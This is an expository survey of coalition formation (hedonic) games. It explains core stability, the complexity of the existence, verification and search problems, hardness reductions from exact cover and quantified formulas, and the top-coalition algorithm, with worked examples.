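# Computing core stable partitions in coalition formation games: efficient algorithms and their limits

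## Coalition formation games, stability, and efficient computation

A coalition formation game models how people or other agents sort themselves into groups. Each player has preferences over the groups they could belong to, and an outcome divides all the players into groups that do not overlap. The outcome is stable if no set of players would all rather leave their present groups and form a new one together. Some games have no stable outcome. In others, a simple procedure finds one quickly, even with thousands of players. In still others, a stable outcome always exists, but no known algorithm finds one in a reasonable time. Which case applies depends on what preferences the players may have, and partly on the format of the input.

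The standard model is the hedonic game, in which each player cares only about who is in his own coalition. It goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), where a player's utility depends on both the goods he consumes and the coalition he belongs to. Greenberg and Dreze found that coalitions may have to transfer goods to one another for the economy to reach Pareto optimality, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. They also introduced two notions of stability against individuals who change coalition. Two later papers gave the model its present form by removing the goods and keeping only the preferences over coalitions. *Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game* (Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez, 1999) studied deviations by groups, and *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) formalised the notions of stability that concern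 single players.

*Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) mentions applications to research teams, coalition governments, clusters in social networks and the division of tasks among wireless agents. The older problems of matching men with women and students with roommates are also hedonic games, with coalitions of at most two.

### The game and its core

A hedonic game has n players. A coalition is any non-empty set of players, and each player ranks all the coalitions that contain him, possibly with ties. He prefers coalition S to T if S is strictly higher in his ranking, and weakly prefers S to T if S is at least as high. A partition divides all the players into disjoint coalitions.

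A coalition S blocks a partition if every member of S strictly prefers S to their current coalition. A partition with no blocking coalition is core stable, and the core is the set of all such partitions. A single player can block, so no player in a core stable partition would rather be alone. Strict core stability is more demanding because it also rules out weakly blocking coalitions. A coalition weakly blocks a partition if every member weakly prefers it to their current coalition and at least one member strictly prefers it.

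The core can be empty with only three players. In his survey of the field, Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, gives this example, where ab stands for the coalition of a and b:

- Player a ranks ab first, then ac, then a alone, then abc.
- Player b ranks bc first, then ab, then b alone, then abc.
- Player c ranks ac first, then bc, then c alone, then abc.

Three players have only five partitions, and each one has a blocking coalition.

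| Partition | Blocking coalition | Why its members prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| {abc} | a | a would rather be alone, as would b and c |
| {ab, c} | bc | b prefers c to a, and c prefers company to being alone |
| {bc, a} | ac | c prefers a to b, and a prefers company to being alone |
| {ac, b} | ab | a prefers b to c, and b prefers company to being alone |
| {a, b, c} | ab | both prefer company to being alone |

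The three middle rows form a cycle. If b leaves a for c, c then leaves b for a, and a then leaves c for b, which restores the first pair. So the most obvious algorithm, which lets blocking coalitions form until none is left, can run forever. This can happen even in games that have a core stable partition. Woeginger gives an example from the marriage problem with four men and four women.

### Stability against single players

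Core stability assumes that any set of players can coordinate to leave their current coalitions. Three other stability notions allow only one player to move at a time, either to another coalition in the partition or to a coalition alone. These three notions differ in whose consent the move needs.

- A partition is Nash stable if no player prefers any such move, whatever the others think of it.
- It is individually stable if no player has a preferred move that the coalition he joins would accept, meaning that each of its members weakly prefers having him there.
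- It is contractually individually stable if no player has a preferred move that both the coalition he joins and the one he leaves would accept.

Each added veto rules out some moves, so Nash stability implies individual stability, which implies contractual individual stability. Strict core stability implies core stability, because every blocking coalition is also weakly blocking. It also implies individual stability, because when a player gains by joining a coalition whose members all accept him, the enlarged coalition is weakly blocking. *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2005) sets out these relations.

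Small examples show that the remaining implications fail. Suppose player 1 wants to be with player 2, who prefers to be alone. The partition in which both are alone is strictly core stable, because 2 won't join a coalition with 1, but it is not Nash stable, because 1 would move to join 2. If player 2 is instead indifferent, the same partition is still core stable, because 2 does not strictly gain from joining 1, but it is not even contractually individually stable, because 1 can join 2 without making anyone worse off. Nash stability does not imply core stability either. Suppose three players each rank the full group first, being alone second and any pair last. When everyone is alone, no player gains by moving, so the partition is Nash stable, but all three players together block it.

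Contractual individual stability is the only one of the five notions that every hedonic game can satisfy. A move that everyone affected consents to makes one player better off and nobody worse off, so a sequence of such moves cannot return to an earlier partition. Each player ranks 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions and can therefore improve at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 times, which gives Sung and Dimitrov's bound of n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) steps. In the three-player game above, the procedure can start from {abc}, let a leave, and stop at {bc, a}. In that partition, c would like to join a, but b vetoes the departure. The game has no individually stable partition, because in every pair one player wants to leave and join the third, who would accept. It therefore has no Nash stable partition either.

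### How to write a game down

The bound just given is exponential in the number of players. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so whether this bound counts as slow depends on how the input records the preferences, which is called the representation.

In a game with n players, the direct representation is a full ranking for every player, with 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries each. For 30 players, that is 536,870,912 entries per player. The input is so long that an algorithm can test all of the roughly 2ⁿ coalitions to see whether one blocks a partition and still run in time polynomial in the input length L. Woeginger estimates that trying every partition takes time of about L to the power log log L, only a little worse than polynomial. Writing out such long rankings is impractical, so research on algorithms concentrates on shorter formats. Most of these cover only some hedonic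 games, but all of them let a computer quickly tell which of two coalitions a player prefers, and therefore whether a given coalition blocks a given partition.

One format lists, for each player, only the acceptable coalitions, meaning those the player ranks at least as high as being alone. These lists keep all the information relevant to the core, since every coalition in a core stable partition is acceptable to all its members. The lists are short if few coalitions are acceptable, but in the worst case they are as long as the full ranking.

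An additively separable game can be described with only n² numbers. Each player assigns a positive or negative number to every other player and values a coalition by the sum over its members. The three-player game above cannot be written this way. Player a prefers both ab and ac to being alone, so his numbers for b and c would both have to be positive, and he would then rank abc first instead of last. Additively separable games can nevertheless have an empty core. In Woeginger's example, five players sit at a round table, and each gives 2 to his left neighbour, 1 to his right neighbour and −4 to the other two. Any coalition of three or more contains someone with a negative total, who would rather leave. Two neighbours who are both alone would pair up. The only partitions left consist of two neighbouring pairs and one player alone. This player and the neighbour on his right would always rather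 form a pair, because the neighbour would exchange a partner worth 1 for one worth 2.

In an anonymous game, a player cares only about the size of his coalition, so his preferences are a ranking of the sizes from 1 to n. Woeginger gives the example of a chess club whose members like even-sized groups because everyone then has an opponent.

The last format is a directed graph. An arrow from x to y means that x regards y as a friend, and no arrow means that x regards y as an enemy. Friendship need not be mutual. With friend-oriented preferences, a player prefers the coalition with more friends and, if the numbers are equal, the one with fewer enemies. With enemy-oriented preferences, he prefers the coalition with fewer enemies and, if the numbers are equal, the one with more friends. Both are special cases of additively separable games. Each friend is worth n and each enemy −1 in the friend-oriented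 case, and each friend is worth 1 and each enemy −n in the enemy-oriented case. These weights work because a player meets at most n − 1 others, so the −1s or 1s together can't outweigh a single n.

### Existence, verification and search

Woeginger's survey also describes a friend-oriented game with four players. Players 1 and 2 are friends of each other, and so are 3 and 4. Player 1 also regards 3 as a friend, and 4 regards 2 as a friend. All other relations are hostile. Three computational problems arise from such a game.

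The existence problem is to decide whether the game has a core stable partition. Here the answer is yes.

The verification problem is to decide whether a given partition is core stable. For example, the partition {12, 34} is core stable. Player 2 is with his only friend and no enemies, so he cannot do better and will not join a blocking coalition. The same holds for player 3. Player 1 could gain only in a coalition with both of his friends, 2 and 3, and player 4 also needs both of them. Since 2 and 3 will not join, no coalition blocks the partition.

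The search problem is to find any core stable partition. In this game, {12, 34} and {1234}, the single coalition of all four, are both core stable, so either is a correct output.

Searching for a core stable partition by hand is easy with four players, because they have only 15 coalitions and 15 partitions. Thirty players have about a billion coalitions and more than 10²³ partitions, so an algorithm has to avoid going through them all.

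### The complexity classes

Six classes are enough to describe how difficult these problems become. The first four contain yes-or-no problems and the last two contain search problems.

- P is the class of problems that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input length. "Efficient" means polynomial-time in this literature.
- NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If a core stable partition exists and verification is easy, the partition itself is such a proof.
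- coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" has such a proof. Verification of core stability belongs to it, since a single blocking coalition proves that a partition is unstable.
- Sigma-2-p, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains the problems of the form "is there an X such that every Y passes an easy test?" The core existence problem has this form: is there a partition such that every coalition fails to block it?
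- PPAD is the class of search problems whose solutions exist by the argument that a directed path with a start must have an end. The input supplies the start and a rule for stepping forwards and backwards, but the path may be exponentially long, so walking along it is not an efficient way to reach the end.
- PLS, short for polynomial local search, is the class of search problems whose goal is a solution that no single local step can improve. One always exists, because a finite set does not allow endless improvement, though the number of improving steps may be exponential.

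A problem is hard for a class if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Researchers generally believe that no efficient algorithm exists for NP-hard, PPAD-hard or PLS-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. Woeginger states verification as the opposite question, whether a blocking coalition exists, which places it in NP but does not change its difficulty.

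PPAD and PLS are necessary because NP-hardness does not suit problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, recall a result of Megiddo and Papadimitriou that such a problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP. To see why, suppose we could translate every NP problem into such a search problem. An input whose answer is "no" would then become a search instance with a solution, and this solution would be a short, checkable proof of the "no". Every problem in NP would therefore have short proofs for both answers, which few people expect.

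### How the three problems come apart

If one of the three problems has an efficient algorithm, we can infer little about how hard the other two are. The table below shows the difficulty of each problem for the core in four kinds of game.

| Kind of game | Existence | Verification | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of acceptable coalitions, or anonymous preferences | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-hard |
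| Friend-oriented preferences | always yes | coNP-complete | linear time |
| Enemy-oriented preferences | always yes | coNP-complete | NP-hard |
| Unimodular hypergraphs | always yes | polynomial | PPAD-complete |

In the first row, verification is easy. With lists, an algorithm tests each listed coalition. With anonymous preferences, it counts, for each size s, the players who would prefer a coalition of size s to their own. If there are at least s such players, s of them can form a blocking coalition. The existence problem is still NP-complete, as Woeginger reports from work by Ballester. Easy verification puts the existence problem in NP, because a stable partition is then a checkable proof, but it does not guarantee that the problem can be solved efficiently.

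In friend-oriented games, by contrast, finding a core stable partition is easier than verifying one. A core stable partition always exists, and an algorithm finds one in linear time, but Chen, Csáji and colleagues (2022) proved in *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* that verification is coNP-complete. This refuted a conjecture of Woeginger's and settled a question that had been open for a decade. The algorithm only has to produce one partition, of a special form that guarantees its stability. In the four-player game it outputs {1234}, which doesn't help determine whether {12, 34} is core stable.

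A core stable partition also always exists under enemy-oriented preferences, but finding one is NP-hard. This does not contradict the theorem of Megiddo and Papadimitriou, because it is not easy to check whether a given partition is core stable.

The fourth row covers stable hypergraph matching on unimodular hypergraphs. The input lists the allowed coalitions, called hyperedges, and each player ranks those that contain him. A table of 0s and 1s records which player belongs to which coalition, and the hypergraph is unimodular if every square submatrix of this table has determinant 0, 1 or −1. A core stable partition then always exists, and one pass through the list is enough to verify a given partition, so both yes-or-no problems are easy. But Csáji (2026) proved in *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete* that the search problem is PPAD-complete, even if no coalition has more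 than three members and no player appears in more than three coalitions.

An efficient search algorithm that either outputs a core stable partition or correctly reports that none exists also solves the existence problem. The converse fails in the last two rows, where the answer to the existence problem is always "yes" but a core stable partition is still hard to find.

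## Why deciding whether a core stable partition exists is hard

Woeginger writes the existence problem for the core with two quantifiers, one for a partition Π and one for a coalition S:

∃Π ∀S: ¬(S blocks Π).

This is the form that defines Sigma-2-p, because a computer can quickly test whether S blocks Π.

The part after ∃Π is the verification problem. If a polynomial-time algorithm solves it, there is no need to search through all coalitions, and the existence problem is in NP. For example, verification is easy when only coalitions of at most k players can block, where k is fixed, because n players form at most nᵏ such coalitions.

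Checking whether a partition is core stable can also be easy when blocking coalitions are large. Suppose each player judges a coalition by his favourite member and breaks ties in favour of the smaller coalition. Woeginger's survey describes an algorithm by Cechlárová and Hajduková for this case. For each size k, the algorithm draws an arrow from player i to player j if i would prefer every coalition of at most k players containing j to his present one. The players on a cycle of at most k arrows form a blocking coalition, since each gets the player he points to. Every blocking coalition of k players also contains such a cycle, so the algorithm only needs to find the shortest cycle for each k. The existence problem for these games is therefore in NP, and it is NP-complete if players may like several others equally.

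Membership in a complexity class only limits how hard a problem can be. To show that the problem is that hard, researchers use a reduction, which quickly translates each instance of a known hard problem into a game that has a core stable partition exactly when the answer to the instance is "yes". Most of the reductions below start from a small game with an empty core and put many copies of it into a larger game. A copy stops preventing stability only if one of its players joins a better coalition outside it, and there are enough of these coalitions only if the answer to the instance is "yes".

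### Ballester's reduction for listed coalitions

Ballester (2004), in *NP-completeness in hedonic games*, proved that deciding whether a core stable partition exists is NP-complete when the input lists each player's acceptable coalitions. He proved hardness by a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance consists of a set X and a collection of triples of its elements, and the question is whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once.

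In Woeginger's version of the proof, each element x becomes three players, x, x′ and x″, with these preferences:

- Player x likes best the triples that contain x, all equally. Below them he ranks xx″, then xx′, then being alone.
- Player x′ ranks xx′ first, then x′x″, then being alone.
- Player x″ ranks x′x″ first, then xx″, then being alone.

Player x prefers x″ to x′, player x″ prefers x′ to x, and player x′ prefers x to x″. Without the triples, these are the preferences of the three-player game with an empty core.

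If an exact cover exists, then its triples, together with the pairs {x′, x″}, form a core stable partition. Every player x is in one of his favourite coalitions, and every x″ is in his favourite one. Only the players x′ would prefer another coalition, but each would need his x to join, and x would gain nothing by moving.

Now suppose the game has a core stable partition. If some player x were outside all the triples, then x, x′ and x″ would have only each other as partners, and every way of dividing them has a blocking pair. So every x is in a triple. Coalitions in a partition do not overlap, so these triples form an exact cover.

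A small instance with the elements 1 to 6 and the triples 123, 345 and 456 gives a game with 18 players. Player 3, for example, ranks 123 and 345 equally at the top, then 33″, then 33′, then being alone. The triples 123 and 456 form an exact cover, and the corresponding core stable partition consists of these two coalitions and the six pairs 1′1″ to 6′6″.

If we replace the triple 123 with 124, all three triples contain player 4, so a partition can use only one of them. If it uses 124, players 3, 5 and 6 are left over, and each is left in the three-player cycle with his two companions. Choosing either of the other triples also leaves players in such cycles, so the core is empty.

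The players x in this proof are indifferent between triples, but Ballester also proved NP-completeness for strict rankings, where no player is indifferent between two different coalitions. With such rankings, every member of a weakly blocking coalition strictly gains, so the core and the strict core are the same. NP-completeness therefore also holds for the strict core.

### Additively separable games

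With additive values, even checking whether a given partition is core stable is coNP-complete. Woeginger's survey gives a proof by Sung and Dimitrov that uses the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. The vertices become players with enemy-oriented preferences, and an edge means friendship. For each vertex, the proof adds k − 2 new players who, together with that vertex, form a group of k − 1 mutual friends. These groups make up the partition to check. If the original graph contains a clique of size k, its members block the partition, because each would have k − 1 friends instead of k − 2 and still no enemies. If it contains none, everyone is already in a largest possible group of mutual friends, so nobody wants to leave.

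Enemy-oriented games always have a core stable partition, so deciding existence is trivial for them even though verification is hard. A hardness proof for existence needs an additive game with an empty core. The five-player round-table game is one, but the three-player cycle does not qualify because it is not additive. In *Computational complexity in additive hedonic games*, Sung and Dimitrov (2010) proved that the existence problem is NP-hard for additive games, for both the core and the strict core. The problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it remains NP-hard even when all the values are small numbers.

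Their proof relied on players who value each other differently. Symmetric values, where i gives j the same number as j gives i, remove this source of conflict and guarantee that a Nash stable partition exists. They do not guarantee a core stable one. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games*, give a counterexample with six players:

- Players 1, 3 and 5 value one another at 4.
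- Player 2 has value 6 with player 1 and 5 with player 3.
- Player 4 has value 6 with player 3 and 5 with player 5.
- Player 6 has value 6 with player 5 and 5 with player 1.
- All other pairs have value −33 and can never be together.

The important coalitions are 123, 345 and 156. Players 1, 2 and 3 get 10, 11 and 9, in that order, in 123. Players 3, 4 and 5 get the same amounts in 345, as do players 5, 6 and 1 in 156. Any two of these coalitions overlap, so a partition contains at most one. If it contains 345, then 156 blocks it, because player 5 rises from 9 to 10, and players 1 and 6 get at most 6 and 5 in such a partition. Similarly, 123 blocks any partition with 156, and 345 blocks any partition with 123. In a partition with none of the three, nobody gets more than 8, so all three coalitions block it.

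Aziz and colleagues again reduce from exact cover. Each element becomes a copy of this game, and each triple becomes one additional player. This player and the sixth player in each of the triple's three copies value each other at 10¼, and the three sixth players value one another at ½. When all four form a coalition, each sixth player gets 10¼ + ½ + ½ = 11¼, slightly more than the 11 he could get in his own copy. The five players left in each copy can then split stably into 12 and 345. If one of the sixth players is missing, the other two get only 10¾ and would return to their copies for 11. All the copies can therefore be stable only if some of the triples cover each element exactly once. The existence problem is therefore NP-hard, even with symmetric values.

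### The second level of the hierarchy

These results left the problem's exact complexity open, because NP-hardness is only a lower bound and the hardness of verification made membership in NP doubtful. *A hardness result for core stability in additive hedonic games* (Woeginger, 2013) settled the question by proving that the existence problem is Sigma-2-p-complete. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (Peters, 2015) extended the result to the strict core and showed that both problems remain Sigma-2-p-complete when values are symmetric and each player gives a non-zero value to at most ten others.

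Peters starts from a logical problem with the same two quantifiers. The input has x-variables, y-variables and a list of clauses, such as "y or not z". The question is whether we can set the x-variables so that no setting of the y-variables satisfies every clause. For example, take one x-variable, x, two y-variables, y and z, and four clauses:

1. not x, or y
2. not y, or z
3. not y, or not z
4. x, or z

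If x is true, clause 1 requires y to be true, and clauses 2 and 3 then require z to be both true and false, so no choice of y and z satisfies all four clauses. If x is false, setting y false and z true satisfies them. The answer is "yes", because x can be set to true.

In the game, the partition represents the setting of the x-variables, and a blocking coalition represents a setting of the y-variables that satisfies every clause.

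- Each x-variable has one player for "x" and one for "not x", with value −10 for each other, and two further players, t and f. Player t has value 14 with "x" and 20 with "not x". Player f has 20 with "x" and 14 with "not x". In a core stable partition the first two are together with either t, which means that x is true, or f, which means that x is false. The player whose statement is true then has 14 − 10 = 4, and the other has 20 − 10 = 10.
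- Each y-variable has one player for "y" and one for "not y". They refuse to be together, and both start alone with value 0.
- Each clause has a player and a helper, with value 30 for each other. The clause players form a ring, and neighbours in the ring have value 13 for each other. A clause player also has value 5 with each player whose statement appears in his clause.

A clause player leaves his helper only for a coalition worth more than 30 to him. His two neighbours together give him 26, so he needs both of them and at least one statement from his clause. His neighbours must then leave their own helpers, which requires their neighbours too, and so on round the ring. A blocking coalition must therefore contain all the clause players and at least one statement from each clause. A true x-statement joins because it would get 5 instead of 4, but a false one doesn't because it already has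 10. Any y-statement gains by joining unless its opposite joins too. Such a coalition exists exactly when some setting of the y-variables satisfies all the clauses.

In the example, if x is false, the clause players can leave with "not x", "not y" and "z". The player for clause 1 then has 13 + 13 + 5 = 31, and the others have at least as much. If x is true, no such coalition exists and the partition is core stable. (Peters also adds a clause that is always satisfiable, which one step of the proof needs.)

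The distinction between NP and Sigma-2-p matters in practice. General-purpose solvers handle many large NP-complete problems well, so Peters expects Nash stability, whose existence problem is NP-complete, to be manageable in many realistic games. Finding a core stable partition, however, would probably take exponentially many calls to such a solver. Peters attributes this difficulty to the size of blocking coalitions. If only coalitions of bounded size could block, the problem would be in NP.

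Restricting the values to a few numbers does not help much either. Peters reports a proof by Ohta and colleagues that the existence problem is Sigma-2-p-hard when every value is −n, 0 or 1. These are enemy-oriented preferences with neutral players added. Without neutral players, a core stable partition always exists, so allowing indifference towards some players is enough to make the existence problem one of the hardest in the class. The problem is also Sigma-2-p-hard for fractional hedonic games, in which players care about the average value of their coalition instead of the sum, even if all values are symmetric and either 0 or 1.

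In a Boolean hedonic game, each player gives a logical formula that specifies which coalitions he approves. Such a game always has a core stable partition, but Peters proved that deciding whether it has a strictly core stable one is Sigma-2-p-complete.

### Simple conditions that make a class hard

For many kinds of preferences, a new reduction is unnecessary. Peters and Elkind (2015), in *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, found a short list of conditions that make the existence problem NP-hard. They assume that each player ranks the others individually and divides them into friends, whom he ranks at least as high as himself, and enemies. Their first theorem has four conditions on how he then ranks coalitions:

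- He ranks pairs in the same order as the partners.
- A coalition with enemies and no friends is no better than being alone.
- A coalition with exactly one friend and at least one enemy is worse than a pair with any friend.
- A coalition with exactly two friends and at least two enemies is also worse than a pair with any friend.

The existence problem is NP-hard for any class that contains such a game for every possible set of rankings in which friendship is mutual and nobody has more than three friends, provided these games can be written down in polynomial time.

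The conditions ensure that the round-table game has an empty core whatever the exact values. If all five players sit together, each has two friends and two enemies and would rather pair up with a neighbour. In a group of three neighbours, the two at the ends each have one friend and one enemy, so either would leave for a pair. Partitions into pairs and single players fail for the same reason as with the original values.

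The proof uses a larger ring of nine players for each clause of a logical formula. Since nine is odd, the ring cannot split into pairs, and it is stable only if at least one of its players is paired with an outside player who represents a statement in the clause. Another group of players for each variable ensures that a statement and its opposite are never both available. A core stable partition therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

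To prove that a class is hard, it is then enough to choose values that satisfy the conditions. In additive games, friends can have values between 4 and n + 4 and enemies −(n² + 2n), so that a single enemy outweighs all possible friends. The conditions can also hold when nobody has a negative value for anyone, as in a fractional game where friends are worth between 7n and 8n and enemies 0. Enemies then lower the average only by making the coalition larger. A pair with a friend has an average of at least 7n/2, counting the player himself as 0. This is more than the average with one friend and one enemy, which is at most 8n/3, or with two friends and two enemies, which is at most 16n/5.

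Peters and Elkind also cover games in which players judge a coalition by its median member, the geometric mean of its values, or the average of its best and worst members. When players list their acceptable coalitions, they show that three acceptable pairs per player are enough to make the problem hard.

Peters and Elkind's first theorem depends on players who are indifferent between two friends. Another of their theorems avoids this by adding conditions on coalitions of three, such as that a player prefers being with two almost equally good friends to being with only the better one. It applies to strict rankings of individuals and to the strict core. Matching problems don't meet this condition because they don't allow groups of three or more, and Peters and Elkind see this as a key reason why efficient algorithms exist for them.

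The method proves only NP-hardness, even for classes that are Sigma-2-p-complete, and it does not address verification. It also requires enough levels of preference to rank pairs freely. Peters and Elkind therefore hoped that games with few distinct values might be easier, but later hardness results for three values and for 0-or-1 fractional games largely ruled this out for the core.

### Anonymous and altruistic games

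In anonymous games, too, verification is easy, but Ballester proved that the existence problem is NP-complete. Darmann and colleagues showed how coalition sizes can represent a problem about specific triples, in a construction that Woeginger's survey reproduces. Their construction is for the simpler question of whether every player can be in a coalition of a size he likes, when each player likes some sizes and dislikes the rest.

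We number the triples of an exact cover instance 1, 2, 3, and so on. For each triple k, we create 4k − 3 players who like only coalitions of size 4k − 3 or 4k. For each element, we create one player who likes size 4k for every triple k that contains the element. Exactly 4k players like size 4k, namely the 4k − 3 players for triple k and its three elements, so a coalition of that size in which everyone is satisfied must contain all of them. If triple k is not part of the cover, its own players form a coalition of size 4k − 3. Everyone can be satisfied exactly when an exact cover exists.

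A partition can be core stable while some players are dissatisfied, so this does not prove that deciding whether a core stable partition exists is hard. According to *Complexity of Hedonic Games with Dichotomous Preferences* (2016), an algorithm can find a core stable partition in polynomial time when players only like or dislike each coalition size. Ballester's result therefore needs players with finer rankings of sizes.

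Kerkmann and colleagues introduced altruistic hedonic games, which start from friend-oriented preferences with mutual friendship, where a friend is worth n and an enemy −1. Besides his own valuation of a coalition, a player considers those of his friends in it, using either their average or minimum. In the selfish-first model, his friends' valuations only break ties. In the equal-treatment model, they count together with his own, and in the altruistic-treatment model, they come first.

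In *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, Rothe and Schlotter (2025) give an example with five players. Players b and c are friends of each other and of both a and d, and e's only friend is d. Suppose all five are together and a, b, c and d consider leaving e behind. Player d's own valuation would fall from 14 to 9, so he refuses under the selfish-first model. Under minimum-based equal treatment, each player's utility is the lowest valuation among himself and his friends in the coalition. In the full group, this is 8 for a, b and c, but only 2 for d, because his friend e is with three enemies. Without e, it is 9 for all four, so they leave. Because this model counts only friends in the same coalition, d can improve his utility by abandoning an unhappy friend.

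Earlier work showed that verifying whether a given partition is core stable is coNP-complete for the selfish-first models. Rothe and Schlotter proved the same for the remaining four models, which use equal or altruistic treatment, each with averages or minimums. They reduce from the clique problem. In their games, a blocking coalition must be small, but its members need many friends. If every vertex in part of a graph has at least k − 1 neighbours there, that part has at least k vertices and k(k − 1)/2 edges. The limit on the coalition's size allows no more vertices or edges than this, so the part must be a clique of size k. Nobody has classified the complexity of the existence problem for any of the six models.

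### Existence and verification compared

The table also includes fractional games. *Settling the Complexity of Popularity in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (2024) reports that both problems are as hard for these games as for additively separable ones.

| Game class | Existence | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| All coalitions listed | open | polynomial |
| Acceptable coalitions listed | NP-complete | polynomial |
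| Anonymous | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Favourite member decides, ties allowed | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Additively separable | Sigma-2-p-complete | coNP-complete |
| Fractional | Sigma-2-p-complete | coNP-complete |
| Friend-oriented | always yes | coNP-complete |
| Enemy-oriented | always yes | coNP-complete |
| Enemy-oriented with neutral players | Sigma-2-p-complete | coNP-complete |
| Altruistic, all six models | unclassified | coNP-complete |

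Woeginger posed the problem in the first row as an open problem in his survey, and no solution seems to have appeared since. The problem is in NP, because it is easy to check whether a given partition is core stable. A partition takes only about log L · log log L bits to write down, where L is the input length, so trying all partitions takes only a little more than polynomial time. The problem is therefore unlikely to be NP-complete, because if it were, every problem in NP would have an algorithm far faster than researchers expect. As a starting point, Woeginger suggests LOGLOGNP, a complexity class that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced.

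## Removing one best coalition at a time

Many hardness proofs rely on small groups of players whose preferences form a cycle. If instead every member of some group prefers that group to any other coalition, an algorithm can form it first and then handle the remaining players.

Let V be the set of players who do not yet have a coalition. A coalition S within V is a top coalition of V if each member of S weakly prefers S to every other coalition he could form with players in V. The algorithm starts with all players in V and repeats three steps until V is empty:

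1. Find a top coalition S of V.
2. Add S to the partition.
3. Remove the members of S from V.

The resulting partition is core stable. Suppose a coalition T blocks it, and consider the first round in which the algorithm removed a member of T. All of T's members were still in V at the start of that round, so they could have formed T. The removed member weakly prefers the top coalition he received to T, so he gains nothing by joining T, and T does not block the partition.

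Each round removes at least one player, so there are at most n rounds. If finding a top coalition takes at most t steps, the algorithm takes at most about n × t steps. Its efficiency therefore depends on how hard it is to find one top coalition.

### When a top coalition always exists

Banerjee and colleagues introduced the top-coalition property, which requires every non-empty set of players to have a top coalition. The algorithm can therefore always find a coalition to remove. If no player is indifferent between two coalitions, the core stable partition is also unique. This is because the first top coalition blocks any partition that doesn't contain it, and the same reasoning applies to the players who remain.

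The common ranking property, which Farrell and Scotchmer introduced in 1988, is a stronger condition. It requires a single ranking of all coalitions that agrees with every player's ranking of the coalitions containing that player. The highest-ranked coalition available to any set of players is then a top coalition. In Farrell and Scotchmer's application, partners share their output equally and rank partnerships by the amount each member receives.

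A game can have the top-coalition property without a common ranking. The three-player game with an empty core from the first section gains the property if abc moves from the bottom of every player's ranking to the top. Then abc is a top coalition of all three players, and each pair is a top coalition of its two members. But player a still prefers ab to ac, player c prefers ac to bc, and player b prefers bc to ab, so no single ranking can agree with all three players.

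Neither property is necessary for a core stable partition to exist. Suppose two men prefer different women, and each woman prefers the man who does not prefer her. No couple is a top coalition, so the algorithm cannot start. Yet both ways of forming two couples are core stable, because one gives both men their favourites and the other gives both women theirs.

Banerjee and colleagues also proved that a weaker condition is enough, as *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) reports. The members of a weak top coalition can be ordered so that the first ones rank it best and the others can do better only in a coalition that includes someone earlier in the order. For example, player 1 may like 12 best while player 2 prefers 123. Player 2 cannot form 123 without player 1, who has no reason to leave 12, so the algorithm can remove 12 without creating a blocking coalition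 later.

### Cases where a top coalition is easy to find

When the input lists each player's acceptable coalitions, the algorithm can scan the lists for a coalition that all its members rank first among the coalitions containing no removed players. This takes polynomial time in the length of the lists. If the scan finds nothing, the game may or may not have a core stable partition, and Ballester's theorem makes it unlikely that any efficient algorithm could always determine whether it does.

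With a common ranking, the scan only has to find the coalition with the highest value. *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (Caskurlu and Kizilkaya, 2022) showed that breaking ties in favor of the largest coalition also makes the partition individually stable. If the members of the chosen coalition would accept another remaining player, the enlarged coalition would have at least the same value, and the algorithm would have chosen it instead.

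The algorithm does not always produce a Pareto optimal partition. Suppose six players can form the coalitions 123, 345 and 456, each worth 2 to every member, and being alone is worth 1. If the algorithm chooses 345 first, players 1, 2 and 6 end up alone. This partition is core stable, because 123 and 456 each contain a player who already has 2. But {123, 456} would give all six players 2, making players 1, 2 and 6 better off and nobody worse off.

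Caskurlu and Kizilkaya proved that every game with a common ranking has a partition that is core stable, individually stable and Pareto optimal. But finding one is NP-hard, even if no coalition has more than three members. The example indicates why. If some of the triples cover every player exactly once, every Pareto optimal partition gives all players 2 and is therefore an exact cover. The problem is easy when coalitions have at most two players, because a maximum matching algorithm can choose many equally good pairs at once.

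Even the best core stable partition can have a much lower total value than another partition. Suppose the coalition of all n players is worth 1 to each of them, player 1 gets slightly more than 1 alone, and every other coalition is worth 0. Player 1 will always leave the coalition of all players, so the total falls from n to just over 1. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya proved that the total in a core stable partition is always at least 1/n of the maximum.

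A fast algorithm also exists when players judge a coalition by its best member and nobody likes two players equally. Woeginger describes the method of Cechlárová and Hajduková, which is essentially David Gale's top-trading-cycle algorithm for exchanging houses. Each player points at his favourite among the remaining players, or at himself if he would rather be alone. Following the arrows from any player leads to a cycle after at most n steps. The players on this cycle form a coalition, and the algorithm continues with the rest.

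For example, suppose that five players have these favourites:

- Player 1 likes 2 best, then 5.
- Player 2 likes 3 best.
- Player 3 likes 2 best.
- Player 4 likes 1 best.
- Player 5 likes 3 best, then 4.

Players 2 and 3 point at each other, so they form the first coalition. Player 1 then points at 5, player 5 at 4, and player 4 at 1. These three form the second coalition, which gives the partition {23, 145}.

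If players care only about the best member, each cycle is a top coalition, because everyone on it gets his favourite remaining player. If they also break ties in favour of the smaller coalition, as in the previous section, player 1 prefers coalition 15 to coalition 145, so 145 is not, strictly speaking, a top coalition. But player 5 would not agree to form 15, because he would lose player 4.

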